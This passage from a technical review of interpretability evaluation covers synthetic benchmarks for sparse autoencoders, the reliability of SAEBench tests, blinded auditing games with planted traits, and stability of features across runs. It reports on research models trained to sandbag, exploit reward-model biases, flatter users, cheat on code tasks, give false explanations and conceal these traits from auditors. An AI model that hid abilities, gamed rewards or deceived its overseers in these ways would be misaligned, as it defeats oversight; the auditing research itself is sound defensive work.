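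Scores on SynthSAEBench have since risen sharply. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes how Anthropic's model Claude raised the F1 from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight, partly by adapting an algorithm from a 2010 paper. With occasional human input, it then reached 0.97. Bussmann reports that a group of Claude agents reached 0.989 with a different method, which checks whether each active latent helps the reconstruction. A commenter on the post about Claude, apparently its author, suspects that many of the high scores come from over-optimising for this one synthetic model. As with labelled concepts, it helps to reserve some synthetic models with different properties for the final test.

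### Using known features to test the tests

Known features also let researchers check the tests they use on real models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) did this for SAEBench. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, covering five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and measured how well each recovered the true features. Chanin then built artificial versions of three SAEBench tests and checked whether the SAEs that recovered the features better got higher scores.

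- Sparse probing, as before, uses only the k latents that best indicate a concept. Some of Chanin's 92 tasks used single features and others used combinations, because one label may cover several features.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned a bias, for example from texts in which every doctor is male. The tester deletes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
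- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a classifier for each of several related concepts, such as four professions. The tester deletes the latents that matter most for one profession and checks whether its classifier suffers more than the others.

The table gives the rank correlation between each test's score and the MCC across the 35 SAEs. A value of 1 means both rank the SAEs in the same order, and −1 means they rank them in opposite orders.

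| Test | Using few latents | Using many latents |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, single features | 0.70 (1 latent) | 0.49 (16 latents) |
| Probing, combinations of features | 0.48 (1 latent) | 0.87 (16 latents) |
| SCR | 0.65 (10 deleted) | −0.64 (500 deleted) |
| TPP | −0.03 (10 deleted) | 0.60 (500 deleted) |

Sparse probing follows true recovery fairly well, but the easier tasks soon stop distinguishing between SAEs. With 16 latents, almost every SAE detected single features with an accuracy above 0.99, even though their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Combinations of features are harder to detect, which is probably why they separated good SAEs from very good ones more clearly.

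Chanin also scored a perfect tool, whose latents were exactly the 4,096 most frequent features. With ten latents deleted, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, possibly because a perfect tool needs only one or two latents for the unwanted attribute, so deleting ten also removes unrelated features. SCR was also unstable. On altered versions of the synthetic data, its correlation with the MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, though each figure comes from only five SAEs.

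The good result for probing supports inferring from some frequent features to others, but it doesn't settle whether labelled concepts are a guide to unknown ones. The tasks behind the figures above used the 4,096 most frequent features, which are also roughly the ones an SAE of this size can learn. When Chanin used single features from the rarer 12,288 instead, probing accuracy had little relation to the MCC (correlations between 0.01 and 0.23). On data where features fired more often or varied more in strength, the correlation rose to about 0.7, perhaps because other latents had become useful clues to the rare features.

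### Noise and progress during training

Chanin then turned to SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B, where nobody knows the true features but a good score should still behave sensibly. Running the same test five times on one SAE shows how much the score varies by chance. For one-latent probing, the standard deviation was 0.009. A tester who runs the test once on each of two SAEs can be 95% confident that one is better only if their scores differ by at least about 3.93 standard deviations, or 0.035. The multiplier is large because five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. A gap of 0.03, like the one between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder in Korznikov and colleagues' probing results, would be too small to trust from single runs.

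A newer version of the probing test, with 113 datasets instead of five, reduced the necessary difference to 0.004. For TPP with 50 latents deleted, the necessary difference was 0.083, nearly as large as the average score of 0.094.

A good score should also generally rise as an SAE trains. Chanin saved checkpoints of four SAEs over 1.5 billion tokens of training. Most scores rose, but SCR and TPP fell when the test deleted 500 latents. Even when it deleted only ten, SCR fell for two of the four SAEs.

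These four SAEs differed substantially in design. Developers more often need to compare SAEs that differ in a single setting, so Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE three times each. Only 7 of 34 scores showed differences between versions that clearly exceeded the noise, and four of those were basic reconstruction measures. A different version scored best on one-latent probing in each of the three sets of runs. This would happen by chance almost 40% of the time, so it adds little evidence by itself, but it shows that a developer who trained each version only once could have chosen a different version depending on the run.

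In another check that is easy to copy, Chanin shuffled a real SAE's decoder so that each latent fired at its usual times but had another latent's direction. The five-latent probing score barely changed (from 0.858 to 0.857), and the score for written descriptions stayed at 0.790. The score for editing facts in the model fell from 0.70 to 0.29. Probing and written descriptions don't use an SAE's directions, so they can't support claims about them.

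Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP and considers the 113-dataset probing test the most reliable of those examined. The ground-truth evidence for this advice comes mainly from one synthetic model, which Chanin helped design.

### Data built on the tool's own assumptions

All the synthetic data so far are sums of a few fixed vectors. An SAE's decoder has the same form, so the tests build in the assumption that researchers most want to check in real networks, that activations have this form. Like label-recovery tests, which cover only concepts that somebody thought to label, these tests are circular because the data contain only kinds of structure that somebody thought to generate.

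Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) explain in *Projecting Assumptions* that different designs also make different assumptions. A latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the rest. A TopK latent fires only when it is among the K largest, so it picks out a range of angles instead. But TopK uses the same number of latents for every input, which suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions.

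Real concepts may fit neither pattern. Suppose a network stores three concepts in the same direction, at strengths 1, 2 and 3. A ReLU latent that fires at strength 2 must also fire at 1 or 3. TopK can't separate the concepts by angle, because all three point the same way. Researchers have found features that depend on strength like this. They have also found days of the week arranged in a circle, which takes two dimensions, while other concepts seem to need only one. Hindupur and colleagues built an SAE that allows for curved boundaries and differing dimensions, and it identified concepts that the standard designs missed.

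A synthetic test can favour one design simply because the data suit it. In Korznikov and colleagues' data, most activations had roughly 20 active features, and TopK always used 20 latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SynthSAEBench is a minimum requirement. If an SAE can't recover features when activations are sparse sums of arrows, there is little reason to expect it to do so in a real network. This argument is good but limited. It implies that failures are more informative than successes, but a tool can also fail because the synthetic task is harder than the real one in another way, such as crowding. A failure is more convincing evidence against a tool when another method succeeds on the same data. TopK's 99.9% shows that the equal-frequency features could be found, and the classifiers' F1 of 0.97 shows the same for the frequent features in SynthSAEBench.

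Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also note that their benchmark reproduces several patterns from real models. Matryoshka SAEs do well on probing despite poor reconstruction, Matching Pursuit SAEs do the opposite, and supervised classifiers beat them all. This is some evidence that the data are realistic, though it would be stronger if the patterns had not been known when they designed the benchmark. They acknowledge that real networks may contain "unknown unknowns" that nobody has thought to model.

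### What to vary

Nobody knows the right settings for imitating a language model, so a result from one synthetic data set is hard to generalise. It is more useful to change one property of the data at a time and find where the tool fails.

- Frequency matters most for discovery. The data should include features that are much rarer than any labelled concept, and testers should again report recovery by frequency band.
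- Correlation can make an SAE look better while it gets worse. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened it, reconstruction generally improved but F1 fell slightly, probably because latents merged features that fire together. Their standard correlations are weak, typically about 0.05, so stronger ones are worth testing.
- Hierarchy brings out absorption. Testers should check whether the latent for a parent still fires when each of its children does. Trees of different depths are useful too, though Matryoshka SAEs kept their lead on SynthSAEBench when the trees were twice as deep.
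- Non-linear features, such as circles or concepts that occupy a band of strengths, test the assumption behind all the other data. The MCC doesn't work here because there is no single arrow to match. Testers can instead check whether any latent, or small group of latents, fires at the right times.
- Dictionary size should range from far fewer latents than features to several times more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend too few, because they believe that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features. This shortage encourages latents to mix features, a problem that a tester would miss by always giving the tool the correct number.

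The range of firing strengths also matters. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso widened it, the directions the SAEs learned became more accurate, but F1 fell because weak firings were hard to tell from interference. A tester who looked only at the MCC would have concluded that the tool had improved.

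## Testing with features planted in real models

Synthetic data come with a complete list of features but may not resemble a real network's activations. Labelled concepts can be tested on real networks, but nobody can be sure that the network represents them. In a planted-feature test, one group puts a known feature into a real network, and another group, who don't know what it is, uses the tool to look for it. The planted feature is a substitute signal, like the pulses that Weber's critics used for calibration.

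### Planters, searchers and a referee

A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. The planters choose a feature, train the network to have it, and confirm that it is there. If the feature is a preference for Italian food, the model should recommend lasagne when users ask about dinner but not when they ask about tax.
2. The planters write down what will count as a find. "Something to do with food" should not earn the same credit as "recommends Italian dishes whenever food comes up".
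3. A referee mixes the planted networks with clean ones, which contain nothing planted, and keeps the answers secret.
4. The searchers work within a fixed time limit. Some have the tool and others can only talk to the model, so that the difference shows what the tool adds.
5. The referee scores the written answers against the planters' descriptions.

The clean networks serve as null controls. Without them, nobody would notice a searcher who reports something suspicious about every network.

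Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. The planters prepared five language models, two of which hid some of their abilities during tests. The other three did not, but could have harmless oddities meant to mislead the searchers. The searchers had 160 person-hours, then another 80 with more methods. To win, they had to be at least 90% confident that each model hiding abilities was doing so and at most 50% confident that each clean model was, with evidence clear enough for the referee.

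They lost. In the first phase they caught one of the two models with planted features but also flagged all three clean ones, so they classified only one of the five models correctly. After the second phase they had two right. If the test had included only the two planted models, the first result would have looked like a 50% success rate.

These searchers knew what kind of trait to look for. In a test of discovery, the referee should tell the searchers only that each model may or may not contain something unusual.

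### Networks built around a known program

Testers get the most complete answer key by building the whole network by hand. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One of their programs calculates, at each position in a string of letters, the fraction of letters so far that are x. For "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network marks each letter as x or not x, then averages the marks. Of its 14 dimensions, 12 hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the running fraction, so a tester knows which direction holds which quantity.

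Compiled networks are much tidier than networks that learn from data. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that most weights in a compiled network are zero and that its features never share dimensions. Lindner and colleagues did produce superposition by compressing some of their networks into fewer dimensions, but components that were entirely zero stayed zero.

Gupta and colleagues instead trained 86 small transformers to carry out known algorithms, nearly all taken from compiled programs. Their training method swaps activations between inputs. Suppose the network reads "aac", where the final share of x is 0, and the researchers replace the output of the component that marks x's with its output for "xac". The program would now output 1/3, so training penalises any other answer. Training also swaps the outputs of components that have no role in the program and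 penalises any change in the answer. Without this second penalty, components outside the intended algorithm still affected the result.

The trained networks have weights much closer to those of ordinary networks, and tests on them revealed a difference between two methods of finding relevant components that an earlier comparison had not shown. But Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs on them, because each network performs a single task and has too few features for a meaningful result. The collection is therefore good for testing tools that trace an algorithm, but poor for testing tools that search through thousands of concepts.

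### Language models with a hidden trait

To test a search among many concepts, researchers train a full-sized language model to have an unusual habit, preference or belief. They call the result a model organism. The researchers know what the model does, but not which direction in its activations represents the trait, if any single direction does. People searching for the trait therefore submit a description of it in words.

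The best-known example is a blind auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. Four teams of people investigated a model with a hidden objective, and three identified it. The model's makers had trained it to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). SAEs were one of several techniques in the game, and inspecting active latents helped teams succeed, according to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026).

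This is some of the best evidence that people can use an SAE to arrive at a concept nobody gave them. But the test covered only one planted trait. Three of the four teams found it, which is little evidence of how many they would find out of 20 different traits. The teams also had other techniques, so we can't credit the result to SAEs alone, and the test included no clean models to check for false alarms.

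A human team can't repeat the search once it knows the answer, so *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the teams with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. Agents also make it practical to include clean models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an agent identified three planted models and flagged neither of two clean ones. The planted models had not been trained to conceal anything, so this test was easier than the other games.

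### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, extended the idea to 56 models. They planted each of 14 traits, such as flattering users, self-promoting or quietly favouring one country's interests, in four versions of the same language model. Two versions learned the trait from example conversations and two from documents describing it. They then trained all the models not to confess to their traits, using a weaker and a stronger method.

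An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation, it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted trait. Because it could succeed with nine wrong guesses, the success rate measures completeness and not reliability.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. In each of the three best tools, a helper model wrote many varied prompts to question the model. With these tools, the agent succeeded in 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% of runs. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, its success rate stayed at about 35%.

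Interpretability tools did less well. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents with the weaker secrecy training, but lowered it by three to four percentage points with the stronger training. SAEs helped little on any type of model.

The averages hide a few successes. One planted trait was scepticism about regulating AI. In one version of the model with this trait, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose latents pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. But two of the questioning tools found the trait in 15 of 16 runs.

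In another model, which cheated on programming exercises, SAE latents clearly pointed to competitive programming problems. The agent saw them, asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. A tester who records only the final answer would blame the SAE for the agent's failure to use the clue, so it helps to score the tool's output separately.

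### Comparing the tool with a simple question

If a model explains itself when asked, a searcher using an interpretability tool may succeed without the tool's help. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed the 720 small models in *Pando* to control for this. Each model is given ten facts and makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car, using a randomly generated rule that depends on one to four of them. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned to give a false explanation, and the rest learned no explanation.

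An AI agent saw ten decisions from each model and had to predict others. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly:

| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Best gradient method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |

Gradient methods estimate how much each part of the input affects the decision. They helped consistently, but only by four to six points in the best case. SAE latents didn't help. Zhong and colleagues also checked the raw signals and found that SAE scores were no better than chance at separating the facts a rule used from those it didn't.

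These results count against using a ready-made SAE to audit a newly trained model. They are weaker evidence against SAEs as a method of discovery, because both AuditBench and Pando used existing SAEs, trained before the traits were planted. If planting created a new direction, the SAE could not have learned a latent for it. The existing SAEs could still show familiar components of a trait, as they did with AI regulation, but they may have no separate latent for a rule that combines familiar facts. A fairer test would train a new SAE on the planted model, with enough examples of the trait in its training texts.

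### What 14 out of 20 can show

Suppose searchers find 14 of 20 planted features. The estimated completeness is 70%, but another 20 features of the same kind could easily have given a different result. For a proportion p from n independent trials, a standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96. With p = 0.70 and n = 20, this becomes (0.796 ± 0.223) / 1.192, or about 48% to 85%. The tool might miss half of such features or only one in seven.

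If the searchers had found 56 of 80, the estimate would still be 70%, but the interval would be 59% to 79%. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many features.

Comparing two tools on 20 features is harder still. Suppose a second tool finds 10 of the same 20. Even if the first tool finds those 10 and four more, only the extra four are evidence of a difference. When two equally good tools disagree on four features, the same tool finds all four one time in eight, which is too often to conclude that the first tool is better.

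The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Four versions of each of five traits make 20 models, but a tool that finds flattery in one version will probably find it in the others. Similarly, AuditBench has 56 models and 16 runs on each, but only 14 traits. More runs give a more precise success rate for those 14 traits without showing much about other traits.

Clean models need the same treatment. If searchers raise no false alarms on five clean models, the interval for the false-alarm rate still extends from 0% to 43%. With two clean models, the upper limit is 66%.

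### Are planted features easier to find?

All these intervals describe features planted in the same way, so they don't account for the possibility that natural features are harder to find. There is good evidence of one way they could be harder to find.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that other researchers or they themselves had trained on a narrow topic. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated passages of text and averaged the difference between their activations:

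δ = average(activation after planting − activation before planting)

They computed δ at each of the first five positions in the text. One model had a planted preference for cats. Translating its δ into words gave "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", even though the passages were unrelated to cats.

An AI agent that received this information identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without it, which could ask each model 50 questions, did so for 39%. These rates depended heavily on what counted as a find. Under a stricter standard that required more detail, they fell to 30% and 1%.

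Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict them slightly better by always leaning towards baking. Removing this tendency made the models worse at predicting the training documents, but two of the three tested got better at ordinary text. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. A tool can therefore do well on planted models by detecting a by-product of planting that natural features lack.

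The method requires a copy of the model from before the feature was planted. For many natural traits no such copy exists, so a tester should report results with this comparison separately from results without it.

### Making planted models more realistic

The first remedy was to dilute the training data with ordinary web text. Minder and colleagues found that even one part web text to ten parts planted material greatly reduced the traces. With equal parts, none of their agents could reliably identify the topic. In one of the three models, though, dilution also weakened the planted belief.

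Later results are less encouraging. Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless traits, including the preference for Italian food, in 61 small models using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that versions of a trait showed up about equally often. In eight comparisons using a tool that describes activations in words, dilution made the trait harder to find in two and easier to find in two, and it made little difference in the other four.

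Two other changes more consistently made traits harder to find. One was working the trait into the model's original training data instead of adding it afterwards. The other was training a clean model of a different type on the planted model's answers. On average, the same tool identified the trait in 41% of attempts on the directly trained models and 16% on the models trained on another model's answers. Szablewski and colleagues also tried SAEs but got so little valid signal that they left them out of the main results.

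Planting a feature can damage a model, so a harder test is not necessarily a more realistic one. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 of the Pando models and found that they had become worse at conversation and that their written reasoning no longer resembled the original model's. Retraining them by another method repaired much of this. A simple interpretability tool tended to improve most at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. Some of the poor results on the released models may therefore reflect the damage. In medical models that Wang and colleagues trained themselves, better-preserved models revealed more about one planted bias but less about another, so there is no simple correction.

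They recommend checking three things before using a planted model: that the trait appears when it should and not otherwise, that general abilities have survived, and that reasoning and activations on unrelated inputs still look normal. They also suggest moving the weights part of the way back towards the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × planted weights

With q = 0.8, one model showed the trait about as often as before and moved closer to the original. At 0.6 and below, the trait became too weak.

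Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data without a specific reason, because it made the models' reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. Minder and colleagues had recommended mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. The two teams used different data and traits, and someone planting a trait can find out which advice suits a particular model by measuring the traces and the damage. Planting each trait by several methods and reporting the results for each is safer still. If a tool finds 18 of 20 traits planted one way and 6 of 20 planted another, the average of 60% does not usefully predict how well it will find natural features. *Would this change your answer* (2026), which uses the same kind of test, acknowledges that it is unclear whether the benefits carry over to natural behaviours.

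### Somebody still chose the feature

People can deliberately plant features only for concepts they already have. Blinding removes the searcher's expectations but not the planter's. If planters think of flattery, political bias and favourite foods, the test shows how well the tool finds concepts of that sort, and the circle described earlier remains.

People who plant features can reduce the problem by choosing traits that labelled collections tend to lack, such as one that appears in only one conversation in 1,000. They can also choose partly at random, as Zhong and colleagues did with their random rules. People still chose the ten facts and the form of the rule, but nobody had to think of the particular rule that a model learned.

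The scoring can also penalize real discoveries. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove their language model's existing oddities before planting features, and they warn that an agent may report one of those oddities instead of a planted feature. Under the usual rules, that report counts as a failure even if it is correct. The referee should list such reports separately and have someone check them, since the tool is meant to find real traits that nobody planted.

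## Checking whether features reappear across runs, sizes and datasets

Most of the tests so far require known answers, such as labels, a list of synthetic features or a description of what somebody planted. Retraining the tool and checking whether the same features return does not, so this test covers every latent, including those for concepts nobody expected. A latent that appears in only one run looks more like an accident of training than a feature of the network, but it is less clear what to conclude about one that returns.

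### How to compare two runs

A tester can change one of three things between runs:

- The random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights. If both runs see the same data in the same order, any difference comes from those weights.
- The dictionary size. The larger SAE will always have latents left over, so the useful figure is the share of the smaller SAE's latents that have a match in the larger one.
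- The training data. The datasets should not overlap, or the runs may agree because they saw the same texts.

Latents have no fixed order, so the tester has to pair them up across runs. Two latents usually count as a match if the cosine similarity of their vectors is at least 0.7. Such a match would hardly ever occur by chance. Among 32,768 random vectors in 768 dimensions, the closest to any given vector has a cosine similarity of only about 0.16.

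But the rule can overlook real differences. For example, one SAE might have the true features "mammal" and "pig", while another has absorbed "mammal" into "pig". Their "mammal" arrows are identical, and the second SAE's "pig" arrow, which lies halfway between the two true features, has a cosine of 0.71 with the true "pig" arrow. Both latents therefore match, although only the first SAE's "mammal" latent fires on texts about pigs. It helps to also run both SAEs on the same texts, correlate the latents' values, and repeat the count at several thresholds.

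### How much depends on the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the language model Pythia-160M, changing only the random seed. They counted a latent as shared if comparing encoders and comparing decoders both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

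Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia with different seeds. In a typical one, about 35% of the latents had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its firing well, but the latent paired with it in another run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activations, but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

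A single repeat shows how many latents return but not which ones are dependable. A latent that returns in half of all runs has a one in two chance of passing one comparison and a one in eight chance of passing three in a row. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on the language model GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match. About 52% of latents returned in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% returned in at most 5%. Longer training shrank this unstable group at first, but its share levelled off at around 8%.

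They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights as a null control. Few of the latents were stable, although their written descriptions could still score well. Checking whether latents reappear can therefore reveal a problem that description scores don't show.

The SAE's design and settings also affect stability. Both teams found that latents returned less often when more of them could be active at once. The original ReLU design was especially stable. With about 60 latents active, Gerasimov and colleagues classed 81% of ReLU latents as stable, compared with 52% for TopK. But ReLU explained 83% of the variance and TopK explained 89%, so choosing a design by stability alone would have meant a worse reconstruction.

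### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that researchers should routinely report agreement between runs. Their measure is the mean correlation coefficient, the score used above to compare latents with known features, applied to the latents of two runs. It needs no threshold. To check whether it tracks the truth, they trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data, where they could calculate both scores:

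| Synthetic data | Match with true features | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 16 features, 16 latents | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 80 features, 160 latents | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 features, 80 latents | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Agreement between runs was never higher than the match with the truth, and Song and colleagues treat it as a practical lower bound on that match. When there are too many latents, several can fit one feature about equally well, so two runs can differ even if both are nearly right. The scoring also widens the gap between the two measures, because the match with the truth uses only the 80 best-fitting latents, while agreement averages over all 160.

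As before, neither score counts features without a latent of their own. In the last row, that is at least 720 of the 800.

On Pythia-160M, the TopK SAEs reached an average agreement of 0.80. This is a best case, since Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest agreement. The 0.80 also isn't directly comparable with the 42% from Paulo and Belrose, because it is an average rather than the share that passed a threshold. If half of all pairs had a cosine similarity of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only 50% would pass a threshold of 0.7.

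Rare latents were also much less similar across runs than common ones. Those that fired fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent ones.

### A theory in which common features return

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg try to explain why some features return and others don't. They postulate a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is an exact sum of at most K features from a fixed list of M, none with a negative strength. The features' directions must also be distinct enough that two different combinations of up to K features never produce the same activation. They call these features atoms.

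Under the uniqueness theorem introduced earlier, only the true dictionary can rebuild every activation exactly with at most K entries at a time, provided that the inputs contain every combination of K atoms at sufficiently varied strengths. A dictionary with fewer than M entries in total would need at least 2K of them for some input. For example, if 10,000 atoms describe every text with at most 32 at a time, a dictionary of 9,999 entries would need 64 or more for at least one text.

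Real SAEs are probably much smaller than the full list and never exact. The recovery principle covers this case. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of inputs that contain each atom, from the most common to the rarest, then an SAE with m latents approximately recovers atom i whenever

p_i ≥ C × (p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + … + p_M)

The sum is the total frequency of the atoms that the SAE has no room for, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. The principle requires training to come reasonably close to the lowest possible error, with the number of active latents set to K. For every pair of atoms, each must also occur often enough without the other, though a second version of the theorem allows children that always occur with their parent.

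This guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank and C is 1, an SAE with 10,000 latents is guaranteed to recover only about the 100 most common atoms. Quadrupling its size would double that number. SAEs recovered many more in simulations, but in both theory and practice they recover common atoms first. The principle therefore gives no reason to expect a tool that finds common concepts to find rare ones too.

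### Three predictions and their results

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg derive three predictions. Many latents in a small SAE should have matches in every larger one. SAEs trained on different data should share the features that are common in both datasets. And a large enough SAE should recover both broad features and the more specific ones within them.

They tested these on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, using about 90 million texts and SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. For SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of the directions in one model and 69% in the other had matches in all five larger SAEs. When they matched latents by firing instead of direction, the figures were 60% and 66%.

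For the second prediction, they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five mixtures of datasets. Between 26% and 59% of the latents had a match in an SAE trained on another mixture, and latents that were common in both mixtures were more likely to have one. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, the share was at most 15% and usually about 1%. However, eight of the ten pairs of mixtures shared at least one dataset, so shared texts may explain some of the higher figures.

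The third test used labelled hierarchies, such as species grouped by genus and family. On average, recovery was best at every level with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. Some broad features disappeared at medium sizes and then returned. For example, the table shows how often the best latent for "starts with a" fired on words with three different beginnings:

| Latents in the SAE | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
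|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's explanation is that a small SAE has one latent for the whole family, a medium one has latents that each combine "a" with a particular second letter, and a large one has room for the parent and the children separately. But the largest SAE could also use 128 latents at once, while the other two in the table could use only 32. When the smaller SAEs could also use 128, the dip disappeared. Too few active latents may therefore be the main cause of this kind of feature splitting, and enlarging the dictionary alone might not recover a lost feature.

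### Do these results contradict the earlier ones?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from dictionary size. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg also retrained three of their SAEs with another seed:

| Latents in the SAE | Matched with another seed | Matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (92%) | 303 (59%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87%) | 2,974 (73%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54%) | 15,881 (48%) |

With 32,768 latents, 54% matched across seeds, which is not far from the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found at the same size. The gap could be because Paulo and Belrose studied a layer inside a language model instead of finished embeddings, or because they required both encoders and decoders to agree, whereas the table compares only decoders.

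As the dictionary grows, a smaller share of its latents reappear, but the number that do rises. Paulo and Belrose emphasise the falling share and say that SAEs seem to diverge with scale, while Peng, Kleinberg and Garg emphasise the growing set of shared features. The share matters when deciding whether to trust a latent picked at random, and the number matters if the goal is to get as many reproducible features as possible.

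The results fit the atomic theory but are not a severe test of it. Since nobody knows the constant C, the theory doesn't predict how many latents should match, and 30% would have fitted it as well as 70%. In simulations where atoms existed and the number of active latents was right, more than 90% of latents had matching firing patterns in every larger SAE, even at a stricter threshold of 0.8. The lower figures for real embeddings could mean that the SAEs had the wrong number of active latents, or that embeddings are not exact sums of atoms.

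### Why an unsupervised method needs an assumption

Repeat runs cannot settle that last question, because every run relies on the same assumption about what features look like. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that, without assumptions about both the method and the data, no unsupervised method is guaranteed to represent each independent cause of variation in the data, such as an object's position or colour, with a separate number.

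Suppose two independent causes, x and y, both follow the same bell curve centred on zero. Then (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2 are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Either pair could have produced the data, so we can't tell which pair is real, however much data we collect.

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, and the seed and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

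Sparsity can distinguish the two descriptions. If x and y are each zero most of the time, many data points have only one active cause. A point with x = 3 and y = 0 has one nonzero entry in the original description but two in the alternative, where it becomes (2.12, 2.12). A method that favors fewer nonzero entries will choose the original. The theorem of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg extends this idea to thousands of overlapping features. But if a network's real features are not sparse, favoring sparsity will lead every run away from them.

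### Artefacts that return every time

Clustering researchers have studied this problem for two decades. Many choose the number of clusters by repeating the analysis and keeping the number that gives the most stable groups. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) reviews the theory behind this practice. Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006) proved that, with enough data, stability depends only on whether the quantity the method minimises has a single best solution. If it does, the method is stable even when the number of clusters is wrong.

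For example, an online shop may receive three equally common kinds of complaint. Complaints about late parcels and lost parcels are similar, while complaints about a chemical smell are very different. With k set to 2, k-means will merge the two kinds of parcel complaint every time, so the result is stable but wrong. If all three kinds were equally different from one another, merging any two would be equally good, so the result would vary between runs even though the three kinds are just as real.

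Stability also does not show that the groups are well separated. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) showed that results vary little when few points lie near the boundaries between clusters, but can also vary little when many points lie there.

The seed comparison above contains a likely example from SAEs. In the SAE with 512 latents, 470 had a match under another seed, but only 303 had one in every larger SAE. So at least 167 latents, about a third of the dictionary, were reproducible at that size but missing from at least one larger SAE. Under the atomic theory, these latents are mixtures that result from the dictionary's limited size. Someone who changed only the seed would have counted them among the most dependable latents.

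Changing the dictionary size and the data is therefore a stronger test than changing only the seed. Changing the kind of tool is stronger still, for the same reason that applied to Hacking's microscopes.

### Real features that do not return

A real feature can also fail to reappear across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic data from 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had their own directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Different runs found roughly the same plane but divided it differently.

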